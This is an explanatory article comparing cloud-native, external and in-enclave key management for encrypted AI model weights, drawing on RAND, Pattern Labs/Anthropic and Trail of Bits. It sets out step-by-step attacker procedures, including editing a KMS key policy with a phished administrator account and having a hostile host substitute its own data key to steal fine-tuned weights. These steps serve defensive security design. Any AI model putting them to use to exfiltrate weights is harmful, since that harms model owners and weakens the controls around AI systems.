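# Key management for AI model weights: cloud-native, external and in-enclave systems compared

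## How encrypted weights, keys and enclaves work together

Key management for AI model weights is the control of the cryptographic keys that decrypt a trained model's parameters. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. Anyone with a readable copy can run the model without the owner's permission. A file of about a terabyte has to be stored and sent across networks in many places, but once the owner has encrypted it, a copy is useless without the key, which is typically only 32 bytes long. The hard part is deciding who holds the key and which running programs may have it.

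A model cannot run while its weights are encrypted, because inference, the computation that turns a prompt into an output, needs the actual value of every weight. Techniques for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), they are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. The key and the readable weights therefore have to be in the same place at some point. The usual way to protect both is an enclave, a program or virtual machine whose memory the hardware hides from the computer that hosts it.

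### The parties and the attacker

An inference service involves a model owner, a service provider and a user. The model owner holds the rights to the weights and wants to keep them secret. The service provider is the cloud or data-centre operator whose machines run the model. The user sends prompts and reads outputs, and may want to hide both from the other two. If an AI lab rents GPUs from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and a hospital sends the model patient notes, the lab is the model owner, AWS is the service provider and the hospital is the user. One party can also hold two roles, as in NVIDIA's reference architecture for labs that install a model in a customer's own data centre, where the customer is both service provider and user. Hiding the prompts requires a separate encryption path, which the model owner can add or omit without changing how the weights' key works.

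Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) assume an attacker who already controls everything outside the enclave. That means the host machine and its operating system, the network, and the storage buckets that hold the encrypted weights. The attacker may be an outsider who broke in, an employee, or one of the other parties, since each party treats the rest as potential thieves.

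*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the enclave technology in AMD's server chips, which is designed to withstand a hostile hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a shared server). Such a hypervisor controls the host, so it can read and write any of the host's memory, pause or snapshot a virtual machine at will, and operate every device presented to the virtual machine. The paper treats this as a worst case for the hardware, not as a claim about any real cloud company.

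The threat model excludes some dangers. An attacker with this much control can switch the machine off, so no key-release design can guarantee that the AI model stays available. SEV-SNP's protection also depends on AMD being trustworthy and on nobody physically tampering with the running chip.

An attacker who can read the storage bucket may already have the encrypted weights, and can keep them until a key leaks or the cipher breaks. Re-encrypting the file under a new key doesn't protect a stolen copy, which the old key can still decrypt. The old key therefore has to stay secret for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

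### Keys, enclaves and proofs of identity

A key management system (KMS) is a service that holds keys and uses or releases them only as its policy allows. For example, a payroll program that needs a database password sends the encrypted password and its own credentials to the KMS, which checks the policy, decrypts the password and returns it. The program never handles the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that decrypting anything then depends on having authorisation under the policy rather than knowing the key. This is mostly an improvement, but it makes the right to edit the policy nearly as valuable as the key.

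A KMS can keep its keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without exporting them. An application sends data to the HSM and gets ciphertext back. Thales' *CKM AES GCM*, a page of the Luna HSM manual, describes how the device encrypts with AES-GCM, a widely used algorithm that also adds a tag exposing any later alteration. The HSM can generate the required nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key, and then append it to the ciphertext.

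Envelope encryption uses two keys. The data encryption key (DEK) encrypts the weights, and the key encryption key (KEK), which stays in the KMS, encrypts or "wraps" the DEK. A lab might generate a random 32-byte DEK, encrypt the model with it, have the KMS wrap it, erase the plain DEK, and upload the encrypted weights and the wrapped DEK to the same bucket. Someone who steals both files can't read either one, because the KEK is still in the KMS. To replace the KEK, the lab rewraps the 32-byte DEK and doesn't have to re-encrypt a terabyte of weights.

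Other names for an enclave include trusted execution environment, confidential virtual machine and confidential boundary. On AMD's chips, a small separate processor generates a memory-encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, where the hypervisor cannot access it. An administrator who dumps the server's memory while a model is running finds that virtual machine's data encrypted. If the hypervisor swaps or replays pages of memory, the hardware raises a fault that the virtual machine can catch.

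An enclave has no secret of its own at startup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat its image, the set of files it boots from, as public, because anyone could reverse-engineer it and recover a key hidden inside. The image is a generic loader that can serve many models. The DEK must therefore arrive after the enclave has booted, and its sender must be able to tell the approved loader from an imitation.

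A measurement is a hash of the code and configuration loaded into the enclave. It is short (48 bytes on AMD's chips) and changes if even one bit of the input changes. If someone adds a line to the loader that copies the weights to the network and rebuilds it, the measurement no longer matches the approved one. But Asad and colleagues note that the measurement "is identity, not behavior", so an image with a back door has a valid measurement too. Somebody has to read the source code, decide that it is safe, and then establish that it produces the approved measurement. The cleanest way to establish this is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source separately and compares results.

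The second half is attestation. An attestation document is a hardware-signed statement of an enclave's measurements, and it usually carries a public key that the enclave has just made. On AMD's chips, the signing key derives from fuses set at the factory, and a chain of certificates connects it to AMD. A verifier checks the document by following that chain and comparing the measurements with expected values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a verifier is difficult to write correctly. A key-release policy states which attested workload may receive or use a key. For example, AWS's sample key policy for Nitro Enclaves, its own enclave product, lets an enclave use the key only if the measurements in its attestation document match those in the policy.

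### How the enclave gets the key

With these pieces the release of a key takes eight steps, which follow the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic closely.

1. The host starts the enclave, and the hardware measures the image as it loads.
2. The enclave fetches the encrypted weights and the wrapped DEK from the storage bucket. It has no network connection of its own, so a proxy program on the untrusted host carries the traffic.
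3. The enclave generates an ephemeral key pair, meaning one that it will use for this exchange and then discard. The private half stays in protected memory.
4. The hardware produces a signed attestation document containing the measurements and the public half.
5. The enclave opens a connection to the KMS under TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites, and sends the attestation document and the wrapped DEK.
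6. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with the key-release policy. If either check fails, it refuses.
7. The KMS unwraps the DEK with the KEK, encrypts the DEK to the enclave's public key and sends it back.
8. The enclave recovers the DEK with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The public key inside the signed attestation document protects the DEK from a hostile host. The host relays every message, so it can copy a genuine document and present it to the KMS as its own. However, the KMS will encrypt the DEK to the public key in that document, and the matching private key never left the enclave, so the host cannot decrypt it. The host also cannot substitute its own public key, because the change would invalidate the hardware's signature. Replaying an old document fails because the host doesn't have the private key for that document either.

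TLS guards against a host impersonating the KMS. Such a host would still not learn the real DEK, but it could give the enclave a DEK of its own choosing, along with substitute weights encrypted under it. A generic loader would run those weights, and users would be talking to the wrong model.

Commercial services already work this way. When a request to the AWS key service includes an attestation document, AWS encrypts the decrypted data again before returning it, so that it can be read only with the private key inside the enclave. Anjuna, which sells software for running applications in enclaves, gives its customers much the same steps, with an RSA key pair as the ephemeral keys. NVIDIA's architecture for customer data centres also delivers the model fully encrypted, and a key-release service verifies the attestation evidence before the workload can read any weights.

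The KEK never leaves the KMS in this sequence, but the plaintext DEK exists briefly wherever the KMS unwraps it, and then in the enclave.

### Extending the protected area to the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor. If an enclave covered only the processor, the weights would have to leave its protection before the GPU could use them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to avoid this.

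In the better arrangement, the GPU has its own enclave features. It isolates its memory, turns off debugging and performance counters during the computation, and signs attestation documents. The weights can then reach the GPU by two routes. In the first, only the GPU's enclave can get the key, so the processor forwards ciphertext it cannot read, and no program on the host needs protection. In the second, the processor and the GPU each have an enclave. The processor's enclave decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and passes them across through an encrypted buffer. This route puts readable weights in both enclaves, so the model owner has to trust both.

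The other way is for GPUs that lack such features or have them turned off. The system attaches the GPU to the processor's enclave, either through hardware that blocks everything else from reaching the GPU or by treating an entire virtual machine, including the GPU, as the enclave. Data then crosses from processor to GPU unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" and name side-channel attacks as one weakness. Treating the whole virtual machine as the enclave also puts a full operating system, and any flaws it has, inside the boundary.

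*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs encrypt traffic between the processor and GPU, and between GPUs in the same protected group, but hold the weights in GPU memory as plaintext. Access controls restrict which code may read that memory. Main memory on an AMD server, by contrast, holds ciphertext. The GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Jain and colleagues are promoting a defence for this gap, so they have some interest in stressing it, but they are describing a design choice with an understandable reason. The weights remain in GPU memory as plaintext for as long as the service runs, whichever KMS released the key.

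### How much one key can encrypt

Model weights are unusually large for encrypted data, and ciphers have size limits. A model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 10^12 bytes.

*Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for AES-GCM, SP 800-38D, limits a single message to 2^39 − 256 bits. This is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB, or about 68.7 billion bytes. A trillion-byte model is about 14.6 times that size, so it needs at least 15 messages.

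A program should withhold decrypted data until it has checked the tag, so it would have to buffer an entire 64 GiB message before using any of it. The chance of a successful forgery also grows with message length, which is why Dworkin advises against using GCM for very long messages. Chunks of 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes) are more practical. The model then takes 14,902 chunks, each with its own nonce and tag.

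When the file is split, each tag authenticates only its own chunk, so an attacker who controls the bucket could reorder chunks or insert one from an older version encrypted under the same key. GCM can also authenticate unencrypted data alongside each chunk. Dworkin suggests including a sequence number in this data, and a model version could go there too.

If a program picks nonces at random, Dworkin allows at most 2^32 encryptions per key (about 4.29 billion), which keeps the chance of a repeated nonce below one in 2^32. Encrypting the whole model once takes 14,902 encryptions, so one DEK can encrypt it roughly 288,000 times, far more than any plausible deployment would need.

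There is also a limit on total data, because each block encrypted under a key makes the output slightly easier to tell apart from random noise. Dworkin considers 2^64 blocks of 16 bytes reasonable for most applications. The 288,000 encryptions come to about 2^54 blocks, so they pass easily. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, an internet standards draft still in progress, supply a formula for people who want a stricter margin. With *s* blocks in *q* messages under a single key, an attacker's advantage in telling the ciphertext from random output is at most

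(*s* + *q* + 1)² / 2^129.

At 288,000 encryptions this comes to about 2^−21, or one in two million. AWS holds its own services to less than 2^−32 by default, and Günther and colleagues note that TLS aims for less than 2^−60. Applied to the trillion-byte model, the choice of margin matters enormously:

| Condition on one DEK | Full encryptions of the model |
|---|---|
| 2^32 random nonces, 64 MiB chunks (Dworkin) | about 288,000 |
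| Attacker's advantage below 2^−32 (default at AWS) | about 6,400 |
| Attacker's advantage below 2^−60 (target in TLS) | fewer than one |

The last row shows that a single model can use up a budget that protocol designers set for ordinary network traffic. This is not cause for alarm, because one encryption of the model gives an attacker an advantage of about 2^−57, which is negligible by any ordinary standard. That advantage is only in distinguishing the ciphertext from random data, and it does not reveal any weights.

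The cipher's limits allow ample key reuse, but a stronger reason for caution is the risk of repeating a nonce by accident. Dworkin exempts 96-bit counter-based nonces from the 2^32 cap, and an obvious scheme is to use the chunk numbers, 1 to 14,902, as nonces. If the owner then fine-tunes the model and encrypts the new version under the same DEK, starting again at 1, every nonce repeats. GCM encrypts data by XORing it with a stream of pseudorandom bits, so XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the shared stream and leaves the XOR of the two sets of weights. Repeated nonces are also likely to reveal the internal value that protects the tags, which would let an attacker forge chunks.

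The other reason is that a stolen key can decrypt everything it ever encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same KMS key. Using a fresh DEK for every version, and preferably for every separately encrypted copy, deals with accidental repeats and limits what a leaked DEK can decrypt. Each additional DEK requires wrapping another 32 bytes.

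These figures could change. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) acknowledges that heavy users may have to replace keys often under the 2^32 limit, and the *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (June 2026) proposes a wider variant of GCM that would permit 2^64 encryptions per key. NIST had not yet drafted the revised standard at the time of the second call, so the 2007 limits still apply.

Size also explains why a KMS encrypts the DEK and never the weights. AWS KMS encrypts at most 4 KB per call, so encrypting a trillion bytes would take some 244 million calls and expose every byte of the model to the KMS in readable form. A 32-byte DEK fits in one call. The KMS uses the KEK for many small encryptions, and AWS avoids the nonce limit there by deriving a new key for each call from the KEK and a random value.

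### What the key cannot protect, and where it can live

Protecting the key does not protect weights that leak through the running program or from an unencrypted copy. The loader has to decrypt the weights to work. If it mishandles a malformed prompt and lets an attacker run code inside the enclave, the attacker can extract the weights in plaintext, even if every check passed before the key was released. Asad and colleagues classify such flaws as outside the hardware's protection. Unencrypted copies are a more ordinary risk. Training usually finishes outside any enclave, so the owner's storage holds a readable model before anyone encrypts it. A thief who finds that copy, or one in a forgotten backup, can read the weights without a key from the KMS.

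Within those limits, the eight steps are much the same wherever the KMS runs. Its location does determine who can change the key-release policy and where the plain DEK exists outside the enclave that runs the model. A cloud-native KMS is the key service of the cloud provider that hosts the model, and the model owner uses it through their own account. An external KMS is one that the model owner runs on machines outside the hosting provider's control. An in-enclave KMS runs in an enclave, either the one that runs the model or a separate one.

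## What design analysis says about the three placements

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare these placements in about a page of their June 2025 paper. They reason from the system's design and assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave. They report no tests of a working KMS, but their analysis is still useful because it shows which people and machines the model owner has to trust for each placement.

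### The comparison of June 2025

A cloud-native KMS is the most convenient of the three placements. The provider already runs it, and some providers' services can check an enclave's attestation document themselves, so the owner only has to write a policy. But the owner has to trust the provider and the security of its own account there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker could compromise either the provider or the account. They add that the provider has physical and network access to the KMS and could use it to decrypt the weights regardless of the policy.

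An external KMS removes the key from the control of the provider and the cloud account, but it leaves the owner with three new tasks. The owner must secure a connection that now crosses an outside network, typically the internet; protect the keys on the KMS machine, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a challenging engineering task; and write or adopt a verifier. A verifier that checks signatures incorrectly could release the key to a malicious image. Accepting enclaves in debug mode is about as bad, because debug mode lets an outsider monitor the running program.

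Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an in-enclave KMS as an extra service inside the enclave that runs the model. The key is generated in the enclave and never leaves it, so the KMS needs no outside connection. The owner still has to build a secure KMS, and some enclaves have no persistent storage to keep the key across restarts. The workaround is an enclave that never shuts down and holds the key in its encrypted memory.

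The paper doesn't spell this out, but if the key never leaves the enclave, the readable weights have to enter the enclave to be encrypted. The owner must therefore check the enclave's attestation document before uploading the model, so this arrangement makes the check earlier and less frequent but doesn't remove it.

| | Cloud-native | External | In-enclave (same enclave as the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
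| Who can change the release rules | Anyone with policy rights in the owner's cloud account; the provider could bypass the rules | The owner's KMS administrators | Whoever can approve a new enclave image, if the rules are part of the measured code |
| Where the plaintext DEK exists while the service runs | The provider's KMS, briefly, and the inference enclave | The owner's KMS, briefly, and the inference enclave | The inference enclave |
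| Who verifies attestation | The provider's KMS, each time an enclave requests the key | The owner's KMS, each time an enclave requests the key | The owner, before uploading the weights |
| Network path for the key | Between the host and the KMS, within the provider's network | Between the host and the owner's KMS, over an outside network | None |

Moving from a cloud-native to an external KMS changes who controls the rules, but the plaintext DEK still exists in two places. Putting the KMS in a separate enclave loses much of the in-enclave option's advantage, because the KMS has to send the key over a network and verify the enclave that receives it.

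### The policy-edit attack, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate the weakness of the cloud-native option with a stolen AWS administrator account. Suppose a lab keeps its encrypted weights in an AWS storage bucket and its KEK in AWS KMS, under a policy that allows decryption only by an enclave with the approved measurements. An attacker phishes one of the lab's administrators. With envelope encryption, the attack would go like this:

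1. The attacker searches the account's storage and finds the encrypted weights and the wrapped DEK.
2. They find out which KMS key wrapped the DEK.
3. They edit that key's policy so that the administrator's login can decrypt without an attestation document.
4. They send the wrapped DEK to the KMS, which returns the plain DEK.
5. They download the weights and decrypt them on their own machine.

The attacker never touches the enclave and doesn't break the cipher or forge an attestation document. They simply delete the rule that required one.

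Steps 3 and 4 could take less than a minute. The download is much slower, taking about two and a quarter hours for a trillion bytes at one gigabit per second. However, a patient attacker would download the encrypted weights before editing the policy. By the time somebody notices the edit and reverses it, the attacker has both the weights and the DEK.

In a less noticeable version of the attack, the attacker leaves the attestation rule in place and adds the measurements of their own enclave image to the approved list. The lab makes the same kind of edit whenever it updates its loader, so the attacker's edit could pass for a routine release. Owners can make the attack harder by restricting who may edit the key policy, but someone must keep that permission so the loader can be updated.

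### Does an external KMS eliminate policy edits?

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an external KMS "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor". The word "eliminates" may be too strong, and they are more cautious themselves a few pages later.

According to their own list of risks, anyone allowed to edit the KMS policy can technically decrypt the model. The list also gives social engineering, a compromised workstation, a leaked API token and a recruited insider as ways for an attacker to gain that access. All of these work against an external KMS too, because the owner's administrators can still change its rules.

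An external KMS removes the hosting cloud account's authority over the key. In the example, the attacker would reach the wrapped DEK but would also need access to the KMS, which holds the KEK. That access could be much harder to get if three people administer the KMS with separate hardware tokens. But if the lab's administrators use the same single sign-on for the cloud account and the KMS, the phished login may give access to both.

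Pattern Labs and Anthropic also allow for an external KMS hosted on a different cloud. The owner must then protect another cloud administrator account, and anyone who steals it may be able to copy or replace the machine that runs the KMS. An external KMS improves security by letting the owner choose who can edit the policy and by excluding the hosting provider from that group, but it does not eliminate the risk from those who can still edit it.

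Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a blog post published with the paper, acknowledges that the decision about which environments to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver". The company was exploring ways for other parties to check the code and run independent keyservers. If two of these parties had to agree before a key was released, no single administrator could release it by editing a policy. Anthropic had not settled on a design and described the work as early.

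### Which attackers can get the key

The table below extends the analysis to five attackers. It assumes that each attacker already has the encrypted weights, that the enclave hardware and TLS work as intended, and that the verifier has no bugs. "Yes" means the attacker can obtain the DEK or make the KMS decrypt it for them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic directly support the first two cloud-native entries and the point about people with policy rights. Most of the other entries are inferences from the design.

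| Attacker | Cloud-native | External | In-enclave (same enclave as the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider insider | Yes, with enough access, because the provider runs the KMS and enforces its policy | No, because the provider does not control the KMS | No, because the hardware hides the key from the host |
| Thief with a cloud administrator account | Yes, by editing the policy | No, unless the same login also controls the KMS | No; the account can stop the enclave but cannot read its memory |
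| Owner's insider | Yes, if they can edit the policy | Yes, if they can administer the KMS | Only by getting a malicious image approved |
| Network attacker | No, because the KMS encrypts the DEK to the enclave's public key | Not from the traffic, but a flaw in the KMS could let them in | No, because the key never crosses a network |
| Thief with a stolen disk | No, because the disk holds only the wrapped DEK | No for the model host's disk; yes for the KMS's disk if it holds an unprotected KEK | No, because any saved key is encrypted so that only the enclave can recover it |

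The in-enclave column looks best partly because of the assumptions. In all three cases the inference enclave holds the DEK and the readable weights, so a provider insider who can defeat the enclave hardware doesn't need the KMS. This matters in practice for Anthropic's planned system. Sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator was not yet well established, so the company said it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. A provider insider who controls the hypervisor could then read the key from the loader's memory, wherever the KMS is.

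An insider at the model owner is the hardest attacker to rule out by design, because a cloud-native or external KMS needs administrators and an in-enclave KMS needs someone to approve its code. If an in-enclave KMS accepts policy changes while running, its administrators have the same power as those of an external KMS.

Removing the ability to edit the policy also makes it harder to block a flawed enclave image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which an attacker starts a retired enclave image with a known flaw, obtains the key legitimately and then exploits the flaw. With a cloud-native or external KMS, the owner prevents this by removing the retired image's measurements from the policy. If the KMS is built into the flawed image, the owner has no such simple fix, because that image holds the key.

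### What RAND asks of keys

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for AI developers, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level lists measures intended to stop a more capable class of attacker than the level below. The highest, SL5, is meant to thwart most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.

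The requirements for keys become stricter with each level. SL2 requires a developer to keep all its keys in a KMS. At SL3, the developer cannot share the devices that store its keys with other organisations, though RAND notes that such sharing is common at cloud providers. Read plainly, this already excludes a cloud-native KMS that handles many customers' keys on the same machines. SL3 also requires two people to approve updates to sensitive code.

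RAND introduces enclaves at SL4, with three conditions. The enclave must include protection against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the enclave and never leave it. The enclave must run only audited, signed code that can output the model's responses but not the weights or the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5 are "effectively requiring" the in-enclave option. RAND's wording supports this conclusion and is, if anything, stricter than they suggest. It requires the same enclave to hold the key, decrypt the weights and run the model, so a KMS would also fail if it ran in a separate enclave or passed its key to a second inference machine. Read literally, the text would require every machine to have its own key and its own encrypted copy of the model. For a trillion-byte model on a thousand machines, that is a petabyte of ciphertext.

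An owner who generates the DEK in the enclave and has an external KMS wrap it has only a weak argument for satisfying the rule. Only the wrapped copy is stored outside the enclave, but the KMS handles the plain DEK whenever it unwraps it. Pattern Labs was also well placed to know what the rule meant, since its employee Dan Lahav co-wrote the RAND report.

There are still reasons not to treat the in-enclave option as mandatory. RAND asks for confidential computing only "when available", and describes its security levels as a rough calibration tool, saying organisations might meet them by other means. It also never compares KMS placements. An in-enclave KMS satisfies only the condition about the key. RAND noted in 2024 that enclave features in GPUs did not protect against physical attacks, so a developer could run its KMS in an enclave and still fall short of SL4.

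SL5 keeps the SL4 measures and adds an "irrecoverable key policy", under which a lost key cannot be recovered. This is awkward for an enclave that keeps its key only in memory, because a power loss makes the encrypted copy permanently unreadable. The owner then has to start again from another copy of the model, which also needs protection.

SL5 also requires the weights to be stored either on a completely isolated network or in a new kind of HSM that holds the weights themselves and permits only inference and limited fine-tuning. Such a device would make protecting a separate decryption key much less important, but RAND knew of no existing implementation and judged SL5 unachievable at the time. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest ones.

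### What the SL5 Standard adds

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the highest level into detailed requirements. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare. It adds guidance to selected controls from NIST's general security catalogue, but not to SC-12, the control for managing cryptographic keys, which it mentions only in connection with code signing. The draft therefore has no rule about where a KMS should run.

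Thiergart and colleagues set two requirements that concern keys directly. First, two people must approve sensitive operations, especially those involving protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, one of the two must hold the highest internal clearance. The organisation can enforce two-person approval technically by splitting a secret so that neither person has all of it. Second, each AI accelerator must have a dedicated secure element for the keys used in attestation and encrypted data transfer, which the host cannot access. This resembles RAND's in-enclave key, but they do not say that the key encrypting the stored weights must originate in the secure element or stay there.

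The draft also prohibits all connections to external networks, which rules out a public cloud KMS or an owner's KMS reached over the internet. An owner could still run a KMS on separate machines inside the isolated network, which may span several sites joined by encrypted links. The draft uses "Weight Enclave" to mean an isolated subnetwork in a single facility rather than a hardware-protected program or virtual machine.

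The two-person rule is the most useful measure in the draft against an insider at the owner, and it works with any placement. A lab could apply it to a cloud-native policy, an external KMS or the approval of enclave images. Thiergart and colleagues also report that commercial accelerators' threat models still exclude physical attacks, so the gap RAND identified in 2024 had not closed.

### Logging and keeping the KMS offline

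Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights, wherever the KMS runs. The log should be easy to check, because an enclave normally needs the DEK only when it loads the model. If a lab started 40 enclaves last week and the KMS unwrapped the DEK 41 times, the extra use needs an explanation. The log is less useful if an attacker can edit it, so RAND's SL4 calls for hardware that prevents changes, such as a one-way link to a separate network. Logging is harder to secure for an in-enclave KMS, because the untrusted host carries its outgoing messages and could discard the log entries.

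One proposal for especially risky models is to keep the KMS offline by default and connect it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. A model that is already running doesn't need the KMS, so a lab that restarts its enclaves once a week could leave it disconnected almost all the time. The drawback is slower recovery, because an enclave that crashes can't reload the model until a person or an automatic process reconnects the KMS.

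Taking the key management system (KMS) offline between uses suits an external KMS best, because the owner can physically unplug it. With a cloud-native KMS, the owner could disable the key between uses, but an attacker with a full administrator account could probably enable it again. An in-enclave KMS that shares the model's enclave can't go offline while the model is running, and if it keeps the key only in memory, switching it off destroys the key.

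A policy edit also persists while the KMS is offline. An attacker who changes the policy during one connection can request the DEK during the next. The owner should therefore compare the policy with an approved copy before letting the KMS answer any requests.

### How often each failure happens

Design analysis can show that a stolen administrator account can give an attacker access to the weights, but not how often attackers steal such accounts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give no failure rates and say that their list of threats is not a comprehensive security review.

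RAND published rough averages of expert estimates of how likely attacks are to succeed. For bribing an insider or otherwise winning their cooperation, the experts gave an attacker in the third of five capability classes a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success, and one in the top class more than 80 per cent. These figures are a reason to take the threat from the owner's insiders seriously. But they are judgements about whether an attack on an arbitrary target would succeed. They do not measure how often anyone tries, or distinguish between KMS placements.

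The missing rates could reverse the ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing control of its cloud administrator account and a 0.1 per cent chance of a compromise at the provider. An external KMS is then safer only if the combined annual chance of a stolen KMS login, a flaw in the KMS and a mistake in the verifier is below about 2.1 per cent. A lab with an experienced security team might manage that, but a small company writing its first verifier might be better off with the cloud-native service, even though it looks weaker in the table.

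## Cloud-native key management as it is deployed

AWS KMS used with Nitro Enclaves is a working example of cloud-native key management. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a detailed review published in August 2026 by the software security auditor Trail of Bits, describes how the connection between an enclave and the KMS can fail. Most of these failures come from how the enclave makes its requests and how the owner writes the key policy, both of which AWS leaves to its customers.

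### How AWS KMS checks an enclave

An enclave calls AWS KMS with ordinary AWS credentials, usually for a role, which is a named set of permissions that a program can take on. It also includes its attestation document in a field called Recipient. KMS checks that the document's signature comes from AWS's own attestation hardware, and AWS does not let customers sign these documents with their own certificates. KMS returns the encrypted result in a separate field and leaves the usual plaintext field empty.

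AWS lists five operations that work this way, and two of them matter for weights. Decrypt takes a wrapped DEK and returns the DEK, which a model loader needs. GenerateDataKey creates a new DEK and returns two copies, one wrapped by the KEK for storage and one encrypted to the enclave. An enclave that has fine-tuned a model could encrypt the new weights with this DEK. The other three operations create key pairs, derive shared secrets and supply random bytes.

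Encrypt is not on the list, so although an enclave can still call it, Trail of Bits points out that the call has none of the attestation protections. This affects a lab that makes a DEK on its own machine and asks KMS to wrap it, because KMS will do the same for any login with permission to call Encrypt. Someone with only that permission can't read the weights, but they could wrap their own DEK, encrypt a different model with it and put both files in the storage bucket. The enclave would then load the wrong model without detecting the swap. Trail of Bits advises owners to withdraw the permission from everyone outside the enclave once setup is finished.

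It also recommends guarding against swapped files with an encryption context, a label that KMS binds to the wrapped DEK and requires again at decryption. If the label contains the model's name and version, an attacker can't substitute the wrapped DEK of an older model. This works only if the enclave chooses the label, because a host that controls the label can swap it along with the files.

The key policy tests measurements, which AWS stores in numbered platform configuration registers (PCRs). One example in AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* tests PCR0, the hash of the enclave image, but the owner can choose among several registers, and the choice affects who controls the key:

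| Register | What it identifies | Consequence for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The exact enclave image | Every new build requires a policy edit |
| PCR3 | The role of the instance that hosts the enclave | An attacker can't get the key by running a genuine image on their own instance |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image | New signed builds work without a policy edit, but anyone who can sign an image can approve it |

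A lab that updates its loader every week might prefer PCR8, since almost nobody would then need permission to edit the policy. However, a policy that tests only PCR8 accepts every image the lab has ever signed, including retired ones with known flaws, whereas testing PCR0 lets the owner exclude a specific flawed image.

### Reusing an attestation document

According to Trail of Bits, KMS accepts an attestation document for up to five minutes after its timestamp. During that time, a hostile host can copy the document from one request into others with a different operation, key or ciphertext, because the document's signature doesn't cover the rest of the request. The document has nonce and user data fields that could tie it to a particular request, but KMS ignores both.

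This gives the host a collection of genuine KMS responses that it can pass to the enclave at any time. It doesn't give the host the DEK, because KMS still encrypts every response to the enclave's public key. How much harm the host can do with these responses depends on how the enclave handles an unexpected one.

A host that can also alter traffic doesn't need KMS to answer at all, because it can pose as KMS and supply a DEK of its own. A loader might then run the wrong model, but an enclave that is encrypting a model would give its weights away. Trail of Bits describes the substitution in general terms. For an enclave that has just fine-tuned a model, it would go like this:

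1. The enclave calls GenerateDataKey through the host.
2. The host discards the request, picks a DEK and encrypts it to the enclave's public key.
3. The enclave decrypts this DEK and takes it for a new one from KMS.
4. The enclave encrypts the weights with it and writes them to the storage bucket.
5. The host downloads the file and decrypts it.

The KMS policy could be perfect and this would still work, because KMS never took part.

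The enclave can prevent this by opening the TLS connection itself, so that the host relays traffic it cannot read or change. The enclave also has to limit which certificate authorities it trusts. A typical Linux image trusts more than a hundred, and a fraudulent certificate from any of them would let the host pose as KMS. Trail of Bits recommends building Amazon's certificate authority into the enclave image, where the measurement covers it, and ideally accepting no other.

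TLS doesn't help if the enclave requests the wrong key. A wrapped DEK carries metadata naming the KEK that wrapped it, and Trail of Bits warns that an attacker may be able to manipulate this metadata. In the worst case, a host that can choose the KEK directs the enclave to one with no attestation rule. If the enclave then used that KEK when encrypting new weights, the attacker could decrypt the resulting wrapped DEK with an ordinary login.

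The enclave should therefore contain the KEK's full identifier, which includes the AWS account and region. It should send this identifier with every Decrypt request and check it in every response. Aliases, AWS's short names for keys, are riskier because the host supplies the enclave's credentials. The host could supply credentials for the attacker's account, where the same alias may refer to a different key.

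Trail of Bits also advises against using the Nitro Enclaves SDK, AWS's C library for connecting enclaves to KMS, in which it found flaws that the host can use to exploit an enclave. Following that advice takes slightly more work, because the SDK adds the attestation document to every request automatically, while programs that use AWS's general-purpose libraries must supply it themselves.

The review lists mistakes for auditors to look for, but it doesn't report how many deployed systems make them. It describes no break of KMS's attestation check itself.

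### A policy that only looks locked

Trail of Bits gives an example key policy with two statements. The first, labelled "Enable IAM User Permissions", allows the account's "root" to perform all KMS actions. The second lets a role called NitroEnclaveKMSRole decrypt and generate data keys, but only if PCR0 matches the approved image. Someone who read only the second statement would conclude that only the enclave can use the key for those operations, but the first also allows "root" to perform them.

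In a key policy, root stands for the whole account, not just its master login. The statement passes the decision to IAM, AWS's general permissions system. Any role in the account can then decrypt with the key, without an attestation document, if the role's own IAM policy allows it. A backup job or an engineer with permission to use every key would qualify. KMS grants a request if either statement allows it, so the PCR0 condition restricts only the role it is attached to.

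Owners can easily create a policy very like this faulty one by accident if they add an enclave rule to AWS's default policy, which is close to the first statement in the example. AWS applies the default when an owner creates a key without writing a policy. It gives the account full access, including Decrypt, and lets IAM policies extend that access to others.

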